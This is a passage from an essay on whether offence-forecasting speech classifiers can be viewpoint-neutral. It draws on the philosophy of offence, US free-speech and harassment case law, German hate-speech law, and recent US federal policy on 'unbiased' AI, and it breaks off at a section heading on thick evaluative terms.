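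On a rival view, a comment is offensive if it merits offence. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson defend a view of this kind about several emotions. According to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that something is funny or disgusting if amusement or disgust is a correct response to it, which is different from causing that response. An audience can laugh at a joke that isn't funny, and a newcomer can miss a real insult because he doesn't know the word. If offensiveness works like this, a count of upset readers is at most evidence of it, and is better evidence when the readers have little in common.

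D'Arms and Jacobson warn against a related mistake, the moralistic fallacy. People who call an emotion "appropriate" may mean that it is morally right to feel it or that it fits, which Yao explains as representing its object accurately. The fallacy is to infer whether an emotion fits directly from whether it is morally right to feel it. Envy may fit when a rival has something good that one lacks, even if envy is bad to feel. A racist joke may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to laugh.

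A developer who thinks religious people should be less sensitive would commit the fallacy by concluding that mockery of them is not insulting, because mockery can be insulting even if people should ignore it. The opposite inference, that offence is fitting because many people will take it, is just as bad. It is easier to make with a classifier because the forecast is a precise number.

Accounts of offence can differ on what it must represent accurately to be fitting. Liu (2021) argues in *Toward a Theory of Offense* that a person takes offence only if he endorses some norm and judges that someone's act violates it. Liu imagines a white supremacist who takes offence at racial justice. He counts this offence as fitting, because racial justice does violate the supremacist's norm, but not as apt, or justified, because apt offence requires a norm that could hold universally. Someone who thinks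 that offence represents an act as a real affront would say that the supremacist's offence is not even fitting. Under either account, the operator has to assess the supremacist's norm before deciding whether his offence is justified, and a survey of people's feelings can't provide that assessment.

Liu's condition also shows how closely a forecast follows the beliefs of the audience. The share of readers who take offence because of a particular norm cannot exceed

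(share who endorse the norm) × (share of those who judge that the comment violates it)

If 30% of readers believe that nobody may criticise a certain scripture, and 80% of those readers think a comment criticises it, at most 24% of readers will take offence for that reason. If the share who hold that belief falls to 10%, the maximum falls to 8%, although the comment has not changed.

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, make a similar distinction for researchers who build hate speech detectors. They treat offence as an individual experience, but the presence of a racist or sexist stereotype as something a culture's norms determine. They recommend that annotators label the two separately. Individuals could then filter out what offends them, while public rules dealt with discriminatory statements. A system could forecast offence, but labelling stereotypes requires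 a judgement about which generalisations are stereotypes, so it isn't neutral in the way a forecast is.

### Four comments that hurt someone

Suppose a former member of a religion writes, "Our prophet invented his revelations to gain power." A classifier predicts that 70% of believers on the forum will feel hurt, and a survey confirms the prediction. Whether their hurt is justified depends partly on two questions that believers and critics disagree about: whether the accusation is true, and whether an attack on a religion's founder is also an attack on its followers.

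Removing comments because they are predicted to hurt people would also protect some outlooks more than others. If believers regard their prophet as sacred and admirers of Darwin don't feel that way about him, the operator would remove "your prophet was a fraud" but leave "Darwin was a fraud" up. It would be treating matching statements differently, even though it gave every hurt reader the same weight.

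In the second case, a woman writes, "I'm white, my husband is Black, and today we've been married ten years." On a forum with many racist members, a forecast of high distress could be accurate. In *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, Cohen-Almagor (2020) argues that when racists take offence at a mixed couple holding hands, their offence has no normative force because its origins are "morally deficient". He argues that only profound offence, which wounds human dignity, can justify limits on speech.

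Few operators would disagree with him about the couple. But an operator who leaves out the racists' distress has judged their outlook, and one who includes it has to weigh it against the woman's announcement. This choice is easy to miss in the fourth step of the argument, which treats all hurt as if it counted in the same way. The operator could try a less partisan rule, such as ignoring distress at how other people live. That would exclude the racists' distress, but it is a liberal principle, and some religious readers would reject it too.

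The third comment is a true report: "In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica." A woman whose brother died there may feel hurt because it brings back her loss, and a nationalist who denies the massacre may feel hurt because he takes it as a slander on his people. If someone then posts that the massacre never happened, the woman will feel hurt again, probably more deeply, and this time because someone has wronged her. A forecast of hurt could be high for both the report and the denial, so an operator needs to know what happened at Srebrenica to tell them apart.

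The last comment appears on a company's internal message board: "My manager has presented my reports as her own for two years." The manager will probably feel hurt, but she has little reason to complain unless the accusation is false. Her colleagues may worry about the company's reputation or feel relieved that someone has spoken up, and a classifier that forecasts only hurt would miss that relief.

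### Weighing feelings without judging them

Someone could accept all this and still argue that an operator should count feelings without asking whether they are justified. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made the most careful case for this in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. He was writing about what a state may make a crime, and he held that preventing serious offence is always a good reason for a prohibition, though other reasons often outweigh it.

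Feinberg compared offence to a nuisance such as a bad smell. He asked readers to imagine a bus on which other passengers do a series of revolting but harmless things. A passenger who can't easily get off loses control of her own attention, and Feinberg counted that as a loss of liberty.

Brubaker's 1986 review of *Offense to Others* describes the two sides of Feinberg's test. The seriousness of the offence depends on its magnitude, how easily people could have avoided it, and whether they chose to expose themselves to it. A legislator weighs this against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, its value to society, the character of the place, whether the person could do it elsewhere with less offence, and whether he acts from spite. Free expression of opinion counts as socially valuable in itself.

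The test would protect many of the comments that a simple forecast would flag. The former believer's accusation is an opinion, and a believer can skip a thread called "Why I left". The couple's marriage matters a great deal to them. But Feinberg did not ask whether the offended people had good reasons. Simester and von Hirsch (2002) explain in *Rethinking the Offense Principle* that he thought people struggle to say why something disgusts them, and that when they do, they usually appeal to conventions that the state should not enforce. His indifference to reasons was thus an attempt to keep the state out of moral disputes.

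Simester and von Hirsch reply that counting offence without judging whether it is justified makes people's freedom depend on what the public happens to dislike. If enough people found begging sufficiently irritating, Feinberg's test could in principle support a ban, even if beggars had no other way to live. They also imagine a man in a garish orange tie. A stranger who says that such ties get on his nerves has given no reason why the man did anything wrong. If the man wears it to an Irish society's St Patrick's Day ball, the other guests may have a reason, because orange can be an insult there. They conclude that the state needs "affront plus valid reasons" to punish offensive conduct, particularly because it tells people that they have done wrong when it punishes them.

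Hiding a comment is far milder than a prison sentence, but a notice that the comment "violated our standards" also expresses blame. Simester and von Hirsch's objection therefore applies to platforms too, though less strongly. It applies even less to a filter that a reader sets for her own screen, because people don't need a valid reason to avoid what they dislike.

In an earlier chapter, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg had warned that irrational prejudice can make innocent activities repel people. He therefore required a reaction to be one that almost anybody would have, "regardless of sect, faction, race, age, or sex". A photograph of a mutilated body might meet this condition. Comments about immigration, religion or the police rarely will, because people's reactions divide along the lines that Feinberg wanted the test to ignore. Operators can therefore count feelings most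 neutrally on subjects where outlooks do not clash, which is where they need neutrality least.

Feinberg also discussed profound offence, which people can feel merely from knowing that something happens. Someone appalled that mixed marriages exist is distressed because he thinks they are wrong, so he is not asking for relief from an unpleasant feeling. Feinberg argued that a liberal state must therefore treat his complaint as a demand to enforce morality, and refuse it. Brubaker answers that this will persuade only people who are already liberals. Someone who believes that desecrating a corpse is deeply wrong may instead take the argument as a reason to reject liberalism. The operator of a classifier could use Feinberg's argument to separate distress based on a moral objection from other distress, but an operator who discounts the first kind takes the liberal side of an old dispute.

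### Offence as a claim about standing

McTernan (2023), a political philosopher at University College London, argues in *On Taking Offence* that offence can do good, whereas Feinberg's comparison with bad smells suggests that it is simply unpleasant and that less of it is better. She describes taking offence as treating an act as an affront to one's social standing. If a man interrupts a junior female colleague or catcalls a woman in the street, she rejects the standing he has assigned her when she takes offence, even if she only raises an eyebrow. McTernan told the Prindle Institute that offence also sends a signal to onlookers and can help to change the norms of respectful treatment. She thinks that in unequal societies, a tendency to take offence at the right things and to the right degree may be a civic virtue.

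On this account, a forecast of "hurt" combines different kinds of reaction. The woman grieving over the Srebrenica report is not offended by it. Another woman may be barely hurt by a colleague's put-down but still determined to object to it. If a filter hides the put-down only from her, everyone else still sees it and she cannot answer. A reminder that persuades the colleague to rephrase it would serve her better.

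McTernan's qualification "at the right things" means that applying her view requires judging whether people are right to be offended, as much as applying Simester and von Hirsch's does. It also requires attention to power. In Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended* (2024), McTernan agrees that people can take offence to claim social power, and adds that the powerful find it very easy to get others to respond. The manager's displeasure at her employee's accusation may reach the whole department before anyone checks the reports. A classifier that counted everyone's hurt equally would not correct for this, and one that gave the manager's hurt less weight would require a theory of who has power over whom.

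Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, gives a different reason for caution. He distinguishes raw offence, an immediate aversion, from processed offence, which lasts because a person has interpreted what happened and judged it intolerable. A picture of a face maimed by a gunshot causes much the same jolt wherever someone sees it. But someone who sees it in a book about war they chose to read is less likely to stay aggrieved than someone who sees it in their Facebook feed without having sought it out. Simpson argues that processed offence always expresses some of the person's beliefs or ideals.

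Simpson then argues that laws against offence tend to create more of it. Social norms influence whether a raw feeling fades or hardens, and law helps to shape those norms. When a law treats offence as a ground for restricting others, it encourages people to think their feelings of affront deserve special concern, so more of those feelings harden, without anyone having to pretend. Simpson offers no data and accepts that evidence could prove him wrong.

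Whether classifiers have the same effect probably depends on how they are trained. If readers can press a button marked "this hurt me", and the forum retrains its model on the results each week, then people who report more hurt get more posts removed. Some will exaggerate to silence opponents, and others may sincerely become more sensitive. Readers can't influence a model this way if it was trained only once, on labels from paid annotators, although its warnings may still lead them to resent the phrases it flags.

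McTernan would not regard every increase in offence as a loss. If people who used to be humiliated begin to object, forecasts of hurt will rise even as their position improves. So although Simpson's argument does not show that rewarding offence is always bad, it does show that an operator who acts on forecasts can help cause the feelings they predict. This undermines the idea that the classifier merely records those feelings.

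### Nextdoor's notice

Forecasts and appraisals mix easily in practice. One example is a warning that Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, introduced in April 2021. Some people answer "Black Lives Matter", the name of a movement against racism and police violence towards Black people, with "All Lives Matter" or with "Blue Lives Matter", a slogan in support of the police. Nextdoor (2021) announced that it would detect phrases like these and ask users to consider editing their posts before publishing. Users could ignore the request and post anyway.

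Parts of the announcement resemble a forecast. Nextdoor said it wanted to prevent language that "could be offensive or hurtful to people of all backgrounds". But it called the feature an "anti-racism notification", described the content as potentially racist, and said the phrases might violate its policy against discrimination. It did not estimate how many people each phrase would hurt or say who they were. The company also banned both slogans when people used them to undermine racial equality or the Black Lives Matter movement, and banned support for "White Lives Matter" altogether.

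The notice was therefore an appraisal based on a rule. If it had only predicted hurt, it would also have had to cover slogans against the police when they upset officers' families, and the announcement mentioned none. The month before, in *Policy updates* (2021), Nextdoor had declared its solidarity with Black Lives Matter and linked to the movement's website, so it was not claiming to be neutral about the movement. Its earlier policy of discouraging national politics had sounded even-handed, but Fortune (2020) reported that it led moderators to remove posts supporting the movement, which the chief executive, Sarah Friar, called "our fault".

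People who think that "All Lives Matter" belittles a justified protest will probably approve of the notice, while those who say it sincerely, meaning that every life has equal worth, will feel accused. Nextdoor could defend its judgement by pointing to how people usually use the phrase. Showing that the phrase hurts people would not be enough alone, because the Srebrenica report also hurts people.

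### A forecast the author can ignore

A defender of pure prediction can accept these objections to hiding comments and propose a more modest tool. Before publication, it would show the author a notice such as "In our survey, 45% of Black members and 12% of white members said this phrase would hurt them. You can post it as it is." The notice names the groups and leaves the decision to the author. He might conclude that the hurt is unjustified, or that it is justified but worth causing, or he might change his words because he hadn't realised they would hurt people.

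This answers much of the case against the fourth step, because the tool does not treat the forecast as a reason to remove anything. The former believer, the wife and the person writing about Srebrenica can all accept that their comments will upset some readers and publish them unchanged. The figures can include racist members' distress without it counting against the couple, because reporting a feeling does not endorse it. The same information would also help a troll who wants to cause as much hurt as possible. Few people will object if an operator withholds it from trolls for that reason, but the operator is then no longer neutral about hurt.

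But somebody still has to choose which facts to show. The person writing about Srebrenica sees how many readers will feel hurt, but not how many will learn something or be grateful that people remember. A notice that appears only for slogans on one side would be biased even if every figure in it were correct. The operator can reduce these problems by showing forecasts for phrases on all sides of a dispute and including favourable reactions. Deciding which phrases are counterparts raises the same difficulty as matching statements, but a mistake now means that the author sees an unnecessary notice rather than losing his comment.

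People also tend to read a warning as advice when it appears just before they post, and Nextdoor relied on this. Los Angeles Times' *Nextdoor says it wants to ‘cultivate a kinder world.’* (2021) traces the company's approach to the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt, who recommended adding "friction" so that users would pause before posting. Nextdoor expected that some members would then decide not to post, and it credited an earlier prompt, the Kindness Reminder, with a 30% fall in uncivil content. A warning that users can ignore may therefore still quieten one side more than the other. Showing the forecast only to users who ask for it would remove most of the pressure, but the people who most need to know how their words will sound are probably the least likely to ask.

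The author must also be truly free to ignore the forecast. If Nextdoor's moderators later remove the post under the policy that the notice mentioned, the notice was also a threat. The worker who accuses her manager is in an even weaker position, because her employer may run the message board and see that she posted after a warning. McTernan told the Harvard audience that free speech is under threat when employers and institutions get involved, because the risk of losing a job puts so much pressure on people. The forecast can inform the worker without pressuring her only if nobody else can see that she received it.

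Under these conditions the reply succeeds for the forecast and for most of the tool. The tool still reflects the operator's view that authors should think about readers' feelings before they post. Most people can accept that view, whatever their politics, but some will not, including the former believer if his community spent years telling him to keep quiet to spare other people's feelings.

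## What the law means by neutrality toward speech

American courts define neutrality more strictly than most operators of classifiers do. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", and judges apply it partly by asking why a law covers one statement and not another. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, applies regardless of what people say. A content-based law applies to speech on particular subjects. If it applies only to particular opinions on a subject, it is also viewpoint-based, and courts almost always strike it down.

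Suppose a city council opens a web page where residents can discuss an immigration bill. A limit of 300 words per comment is content-neutral. A ban on every topic except the bill is content-based but viewpoint-neutral, because it restricts supporters and opponents equally. A ban on saying that immigration does harm is viewpoint-based. Courts generally let a council keep such a page on topic but do not let it exclude one side.

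Whether a content-based law also discriminates by viewpoint can affect whether courts uphold it, as Vidal v. Elster (2024) shows. Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark for T-shirts, but federal law bars marks that name a living person without that person's consent. The Supreme Court upheld this rule. It is content-based because it depends on whether a mark contains a name, but it is viewpoint-neutral because it would also have blocked a mark that praised Trump without his consent.

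### Speech that upsets its audience

The Supreme Court has been suspicious of rules against offensive speech for more than fifty years, though these rules also seem viewpoint-neutral, since people of any opinion can give offence. In 1968 Paul Cohen walked through a Los Angeles courthouse in a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft" on it, to protest against conscription for the Vietnam War. A court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for disturbing the peace by "offensive conduct".

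In Cohen v. California (1971), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that people who disliked the jacket could look away. He argued that if the state could silence a speaker merely to spare unwilling listeners, a majority could silence dissenters whenever it liked. He also doubted that officials could remove a word without removing part of an idea. He wrote that "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric" and that people choose words for their emotional force as well as their literal meaning. Advising authors to remove swearing, as some tools do, assumes that the message survives the edit. It often does, but "I oppose conscription" would not have expressed what Cohen felt about the draft.

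Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement (1992) bears more directly on the argument that merely forecasting people's reactions takes no side. The Georgia county charged groups up to $1,000 a day for a permit to demonstrate, and an official could set the fee according to the expected cost of keeping order. The county had adopted the rule after civil rights marches in 1987 drew hostile crowds and cost more than $670,000 to police. The Nationalist Movement, which wanted to protest against the Martin Luther King holiday, refused to pay a $100 fee.

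That fee covered only the official's time, but the Court, again by five to four, struck down the whole scheme. Justice Harry Blackmun explained that, to estimate the cost of policing, the official had to examine the message and predict how the public would respond to it. "Listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation," he wrote. Even if the official had predicted the crowd perfectly and had no opinion about the marchers, the fee would still have been highest for whichever group the local people hated most.

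### The case of The Slants

The Slants, an Asian-American rock band, named themselves after a slur to take away its force. Their singer, Simon Tam, applied to register the name as a trademark. The Patent and Trademark Office refused, because federal law barred marks that may disparage "persons, living or dead, institutions, beliefs, or national symbols".

The office's procedure resembled a speech classifier run by hand. An examiner worked out what a name was likely to mean and whether it referred to an identifiable group. If it did, he predicted whether a "substantial composite" of that group, not necessarily a majority, would find it disparaging by contemporary attitudes. The applicant's good intentions and own membership of the group made no difference. Against The Slants, the examiner cited dictionaries, a cancelled performance and complaints from bloggers.

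The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). All eight justices who took part agreed that it discriminated by viewpoint, but they split four to four on the reasons. Justice Samuel Alito, writing partly for the whole Court, addressed the government's defences in turn.

The government argued that a registered trademark is its own speech. It may take sides when it speaks for itself. During the Second World War, for example, it printed posters urging people to buy war bonds and did not have to print others opposing them. But officials do not write or edit trademarks. If registered trademarks were government speech, Alito wrote, the government would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently", because it had registered both "Abolish Abortion" and "I Stand With Planned Parenthood".

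Alito and three colleagues also rejected a comparison with public subsidies, where the state can sometimes choose which messages to fund. Tam received no money and had paid a $275 fee. A closer comparison was a forum that the government opens to private speakers for limited purposes. In such a forum, the government may restrict subjects and speakers but may not discriminate by viewpoint.

The remaining question was whether the ban discriminated by viewpoint. Alito accepted that it applied even-handedly to marks that "damn Democrats and Republicans, capitalists and socialists", but held that it still discriminated because "Giving offense is a viewpoint."

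Finally, Alito asked whether the government had a good enough reason for the ban. He applied the lenient test for commercial speech, which requires a substantial interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Protecting people from offensive ideas could not count as such an interest, because the First Amendment exists partly to protect those ideas. Keeping commerce free of discrimination might count, but the ban, which he called "a happy-talk clause", went far beyond that goal and would have covered even a trademark like "Down with racists".

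Taken literally, his sentence about offence is hard to defend. Two people can give offence for opposite reasons, and Tam did not mean to demean anyone. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four, gave a better argument. He asked whether the government had singled out some messages within a subject because of the views they express. Here, applicants could register a friendly or neutral mark about people, institutions, beliefs or national symbols but not a derogatory one, so the law favoured approval over criticism.

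Applying the law to every group did not make it neutral. "To prohibit all sides from criticizing their opponents makes a law more viewpoint based," Kennedy wrote. Under the government's reasoning, he argued, a law that let people praise public officials but not condemn them would be neutral.

Kennedy also rejected the defence that the office had only predicted how Asian-Americans would react and felt no hostility of its own. He argued that the state still discriminates when it ties censorship to an audience's reaction, particularly when the state itself decides what that reaction would be. People who dislike a message at first may think about it and become more tolerant, as Tam hoped they would, but the office still counted its prediction against him.

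### What Matal implies for an even-handed classifier

If the city council installed a classifier that hid any comment likely to offend 30% of any group, the classifier would hide "bigot" and "traitor" alike, and so achieve what Patten calls neutrality of treatment. It would still be viewpoint-based by Kennedy's test, because it would let residents praise the mayor, the police or a church as warmly as they like but limit how harshly they could attack them. An offence score burdens people who have an accusation to make more than people who are content. The employee who says that her manager stole her reports needs words that will hurt, unlike a colleague who admires the same manager.

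At least one federal appeals court has applied Kennedy's reasoning to ordinary rules of civility, although the reasoning may seem too broad, since any rule against insults permits compliments. In Ison v. Madison Local School District (2021), an Ohio school board had forbidden "abusive", "personally directed" and "antagonistic" remarks at its public meetings, and the court found that this discriminated by viewpoint. Courts may be more willing to accept rules about vocabulary. When the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "immoral or scandalous" trademarks in Iancu v. Brunetti (2019), Alito suggested that Congress could still refuse to register trademarks containing vulgar words that play no real part in expressing an idea. So a public body could probably defend a filter for swear words more easily than a system that scores speech for offensiveness, although Cohen's jacket shows that a swear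 word can be part of the idea.

The council also could not solve its problem by protecting only the groups that most need it. R.A.V. v. St. Paul (1992) arose after teenagers burned a cross in a Black family's yard. The city had banned symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on grounds such as race or religion. The state's highest court had narrowed the ban to "fighting words", insults likely to provoke immediate violence, which the government may prohibit, but the Supreme Court still struck it down. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that, under the ban, a sign could insult all anti-Catholic bigots but not all "papists". A government rule against insulting certain groups therefore favours one side of an argument. After Matal, even a rule against insulting anyone counts as favouring approval over criticism.

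A federal appeals court has already ruled on a real, if crude, filter of this kind. The National Institutes of Health, a US government agency that funds medical research, hid comments on its social media pages if they contained words such as "animal", "testing" or "cruel", saying that it was removing off-topic comments. In People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak (2024), the court held that this violated the First Amendment. The agency often posted about research on animals, so a comment about animal testing could well be on topic. The court did not need to decide whether the filter discriminated by viewpoint, but words like "cruel" are plainly more useful to opponents of animal experiments than to defenders.

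### The reasonable person

The same legal system considers hearers' reactions in workplace harassment cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds including race, religion and sex, and courts treat a sufficiently hostile working environment as discrimination. In R.A.V., Scalia explained that a law aimed at discriminatory conduct can reach some speech incidentally. How much speech it can reach is still disputed. As an appeals judge in Saxe v. State College Area School District (2001), Alito wrote that harassment law has no blanket exemption from the First Amendment.

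Teresa Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company. Its president called her "a dumb ass woman" in front of others and suggested that they go to a hotel to negotiate her raise. He also asked female employees to take coins from his front trouser pocket. A lower court thought his remarks would offend a reasonable woman but were not bad enough to cause serious psychological harm, so she lost. In Harris v. Forklift Systems (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that she did not have to prove such harm.

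Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's test requires that the employee perceive the environment as abusive and that a reasonable person find it hostile or abusive too. Courts should consider how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating or merely an offensive remark, and whether it interfered with the employee's work. A classifier that scores comments one at a time cannot apply this test, because it can't measure how often similar comments were made.

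Whether Harris felt abused is a question of fact. Applying the other half of the test, how a reasonable person would react, means judging whether a reaction is warranted. It is worded as a prediction, but nobody can survey reasonable people without first deciding who is reasonable. If 80% of the staff at a company had grown used to the president's jokes and would shrug them off, a court could still conclude that a reasonable person would not, because the staff put up with too much.

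The appraisal is easier to see in Ellison v. Brady (1991), which a federal appeals court decided two years before Harris. Kerry Ellison worked for the tax service in California. A colleague she hardly knew gave her a note saying he had cried over her, then sent her a three-page letter that frightened her. The trial judge called his conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial". The appeals court reversed that ruling and asked how a "reasonable woman" would have seen it. The majority wrote that a standard that ignored sex tended to be male-biased. Because women are much more often victims of rape and sexual assault, they have more reason to worry that a persistent admirer may become violent.

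The majority gave a reason why fear was justified, rather than counting how many women the letter would have frightened. It also said that employers need not accommodate the unusual concerns of a "hyper-sensitive employee", so some sincere distress would not count, however strong. The dissenting judge objected that Title VII aims at a workplace that is neutral between the sexes. The Supreme Court used the term "reasonable person" in Harris, and in Oncale v. Sundowner (1998) it added that this means a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position. Scalia wrote in Oncale that a football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks as he runs onto the field does not create a hostile environment, but that the coach's secretary might reasonably object to the same gesture.

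A developer could borrow this approach and ask annotators to label whatever would offend "a reasonable reader". This would exclude the racists' distress at the married couple's announcement, which a plain forecast of hurt includes. But each annotator would have to decide which reactions are reasonable, and merging their labels would hide their disagreements. Courts, by contrast, have to give reasons that the losing side can read and challenge on appeal. Even so, Scalia complained in Harris that adding "reasonable" does little to clarify a word as vague as "abusive" and leaves juries with little guidance.

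### A law that takes a side

German law is more explicit about the judgement it contains. Section 130 of the criminal code punishes Holocaust denial and incitement to hatred against national, racial and religious groups. Since 2005 it has also punished people who disturb the public peace by approving of, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule in a way that violates the dignity of its victims. Officials used this provision to ban a march in Wunsiedel in memory of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy.

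Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the provision in 2009. The constitution normally allows only "general" laws to limit opinions, and the judges admitted that this law was not general because it targeted one opinion. They allowed it as a unique exception, reasoning that the postwar constitution was itself a rejection of Nazi rule. They also held that the state cannot ban an opinion merely because it is Nazi, and that the speech must endanger the peace.

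An American legislature that wanted the same result would have to look for a rule that doesn't single out a viewpoint, such as a ban on inciting violence. The German provision does not apply to someone who glorifies Stalin, and the judges acknowledged this. A platform could likewise name the outlook its policy prompt excludes and explain why. It would give up viewpoint neutrality, but users would know what the platform had decided and could dispute it.

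### Why private sites may be partial

The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so Texas passed a law that barred the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida passed a related law. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform that selects and ranks posts for its main feed is expressing itself, as a newspaper editor does.

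Texas argued that the feeds were skewed against conservatives. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a filing by a technology policy think tank, quotes the Court's answer that governments have no business deciding "the right balance of private expression". A state therefore cannot force a platform's main feed to be neutral just because it thinks the feed is biased. The refugee charity and the anti-immigration party can run one-sided forums, and a general newspaper that promises neutrality does so by choice.

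The ruling may protect some classifiers less than others. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when platform owners tell an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what is hateful. By her reasoning, a company that writes a detailed policy prompt would have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that leaves the whole judgement to a model.

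### Official demands for neutral AI

Since 2025 the US government has been asking for neutral AI. Its demands concern the answers that chatbots and similar systems give much more than classifiers that judge what people write, but they matter here because they are the most prominent official attempts to define neutrality for AI.

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers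 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

This is mainly neutrality of intent, since an unintended slant does not breach the rule about developers. The rule also exempts visible judgements, which makes it partly a rule about disclosure. The order's own justification is not neutral, because it names one contested outlook as a dogma and mentions no rival. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from such dogmas means in practice, since it surely cannot mean that algorithms must favour discrimination.

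Supporters can answer that the government is only choosing what it buys. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order says that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Matal gives this argument some support, because an agency that uses a model to write its own letters is speaking for itself and may choose its viewpoint. The argument would be weaker if the order led companies to change the models they sell to everyone else.

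*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and procurement. His memorandum of 11 December 2025 repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI", so the version that agencies must write into contracts names no particular dogma. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report biased answers. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract.

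The policy comes closest to addressing classifiers where it lets an agency that wants more assurance ask which outputs a vendor's moderation and safety filters block, and whether a reseller has added classifiers of its own. The agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. These filters mostly check what the model writes. But the memorandum covers any language model an agency buys, whatever its use, so it would apply to one that sorted comments from the public. It would not automatically apply to an older kind of classifier that returns only a number.

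The order and the memorandum are both in force in December 2026. Agencies had until March to update their procurement rules. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) presents the new contract terms as a way to maintain public trust. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a broader policy that would affect private companies whether or not they sell to the government. A separate executive order in December 2025 had instructed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The FTC responded with a draft, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

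*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the theory that AI companies lead people to expect a system to pursue the user's objectives as well as it can. Under this theory, a company that secretly steers the system towards an ideological objective may be deceiving users. Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by telling users what it has done, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

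The draft thus equates neutrality with serving what the user wants. The legal test is whether something is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, which requires the same kind of judgment as the reasonable person standard in Harris. A survey can show what people expect from a chatbot, but the FTC would still have to decide which expectations are reasonable. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* identifies a similar ambiguity in the word "accuracy", which could mean that a model faithfully reflects its training data, even if the data are skewed, or that the data should reflect the world.

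Fighting bias can count as deception under this theory. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report the FTC's view that companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC (2026) accused Colorado of apparently coercing companies into changing their models' output to serve the state's ideological objectives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented the policy as a contribution to American dominance in AI. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) agrees that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue, because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. However, it says the draft policy overlooks part of the problem.

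Szóka and colleagues reply that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". They cite a 2004 petition that asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman declined because he could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. They accept that the FTC can act against advertising claims it can check objectively, such as a promise that a book will prevent disease. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to respond that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgement. That defence is stronger when a company has broken a specific promise than when the FTC has to infer the promise from the general way companies advertise AI.

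As of December 2026 the statement appears to still be a draft, and public comment closed on 31 July. Its examples concern answers, but its logic could extend to speech classifiers. In February 2026 the FTC sent Apple News a warning, which suggested that the way the service picks stories could deceive its users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees much the same reasoning in that warning. A supplier that advertised a comment filter as politically unbiased, while secretly tuning it against one side, would also be open to a charge of deception. If the supplier had promised that matching insults from both sides would receive the same verdict, an investigator could test the promise by submitting them, whereas a promise only to be "fair" would first require the investigator to decide what fairness means.

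## Rude, toxic, hateful: labels that describe and evaluate at once

"Fair" is hard to investigate because it praises as well as describes. Speech classifiers mostly return words of blame, such as "rude", which describe what a comment does and also criticise it. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate thick terms, and other examples are "cruel", "lewd" and "generous". Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe very little.

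The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that the world guides how people apply these concepts and that the concepts guide action. Whether a remark was rude depends on what the speaker said and to whom, and if it was rude, the speaker usually has a reason to apologise. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" to argue that no sharp line divides facts from values. A historian may write that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion. Evidence can support or refute that explanation, but a historian who calls the king cruel is not neutral about him.

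If the description in a thick term could be separated from the criticism, a developer could train a classifier on the description alone and leave the criticism to other people. Whether they can be separated is an old dispute.

### Splitting the description from the evaluation

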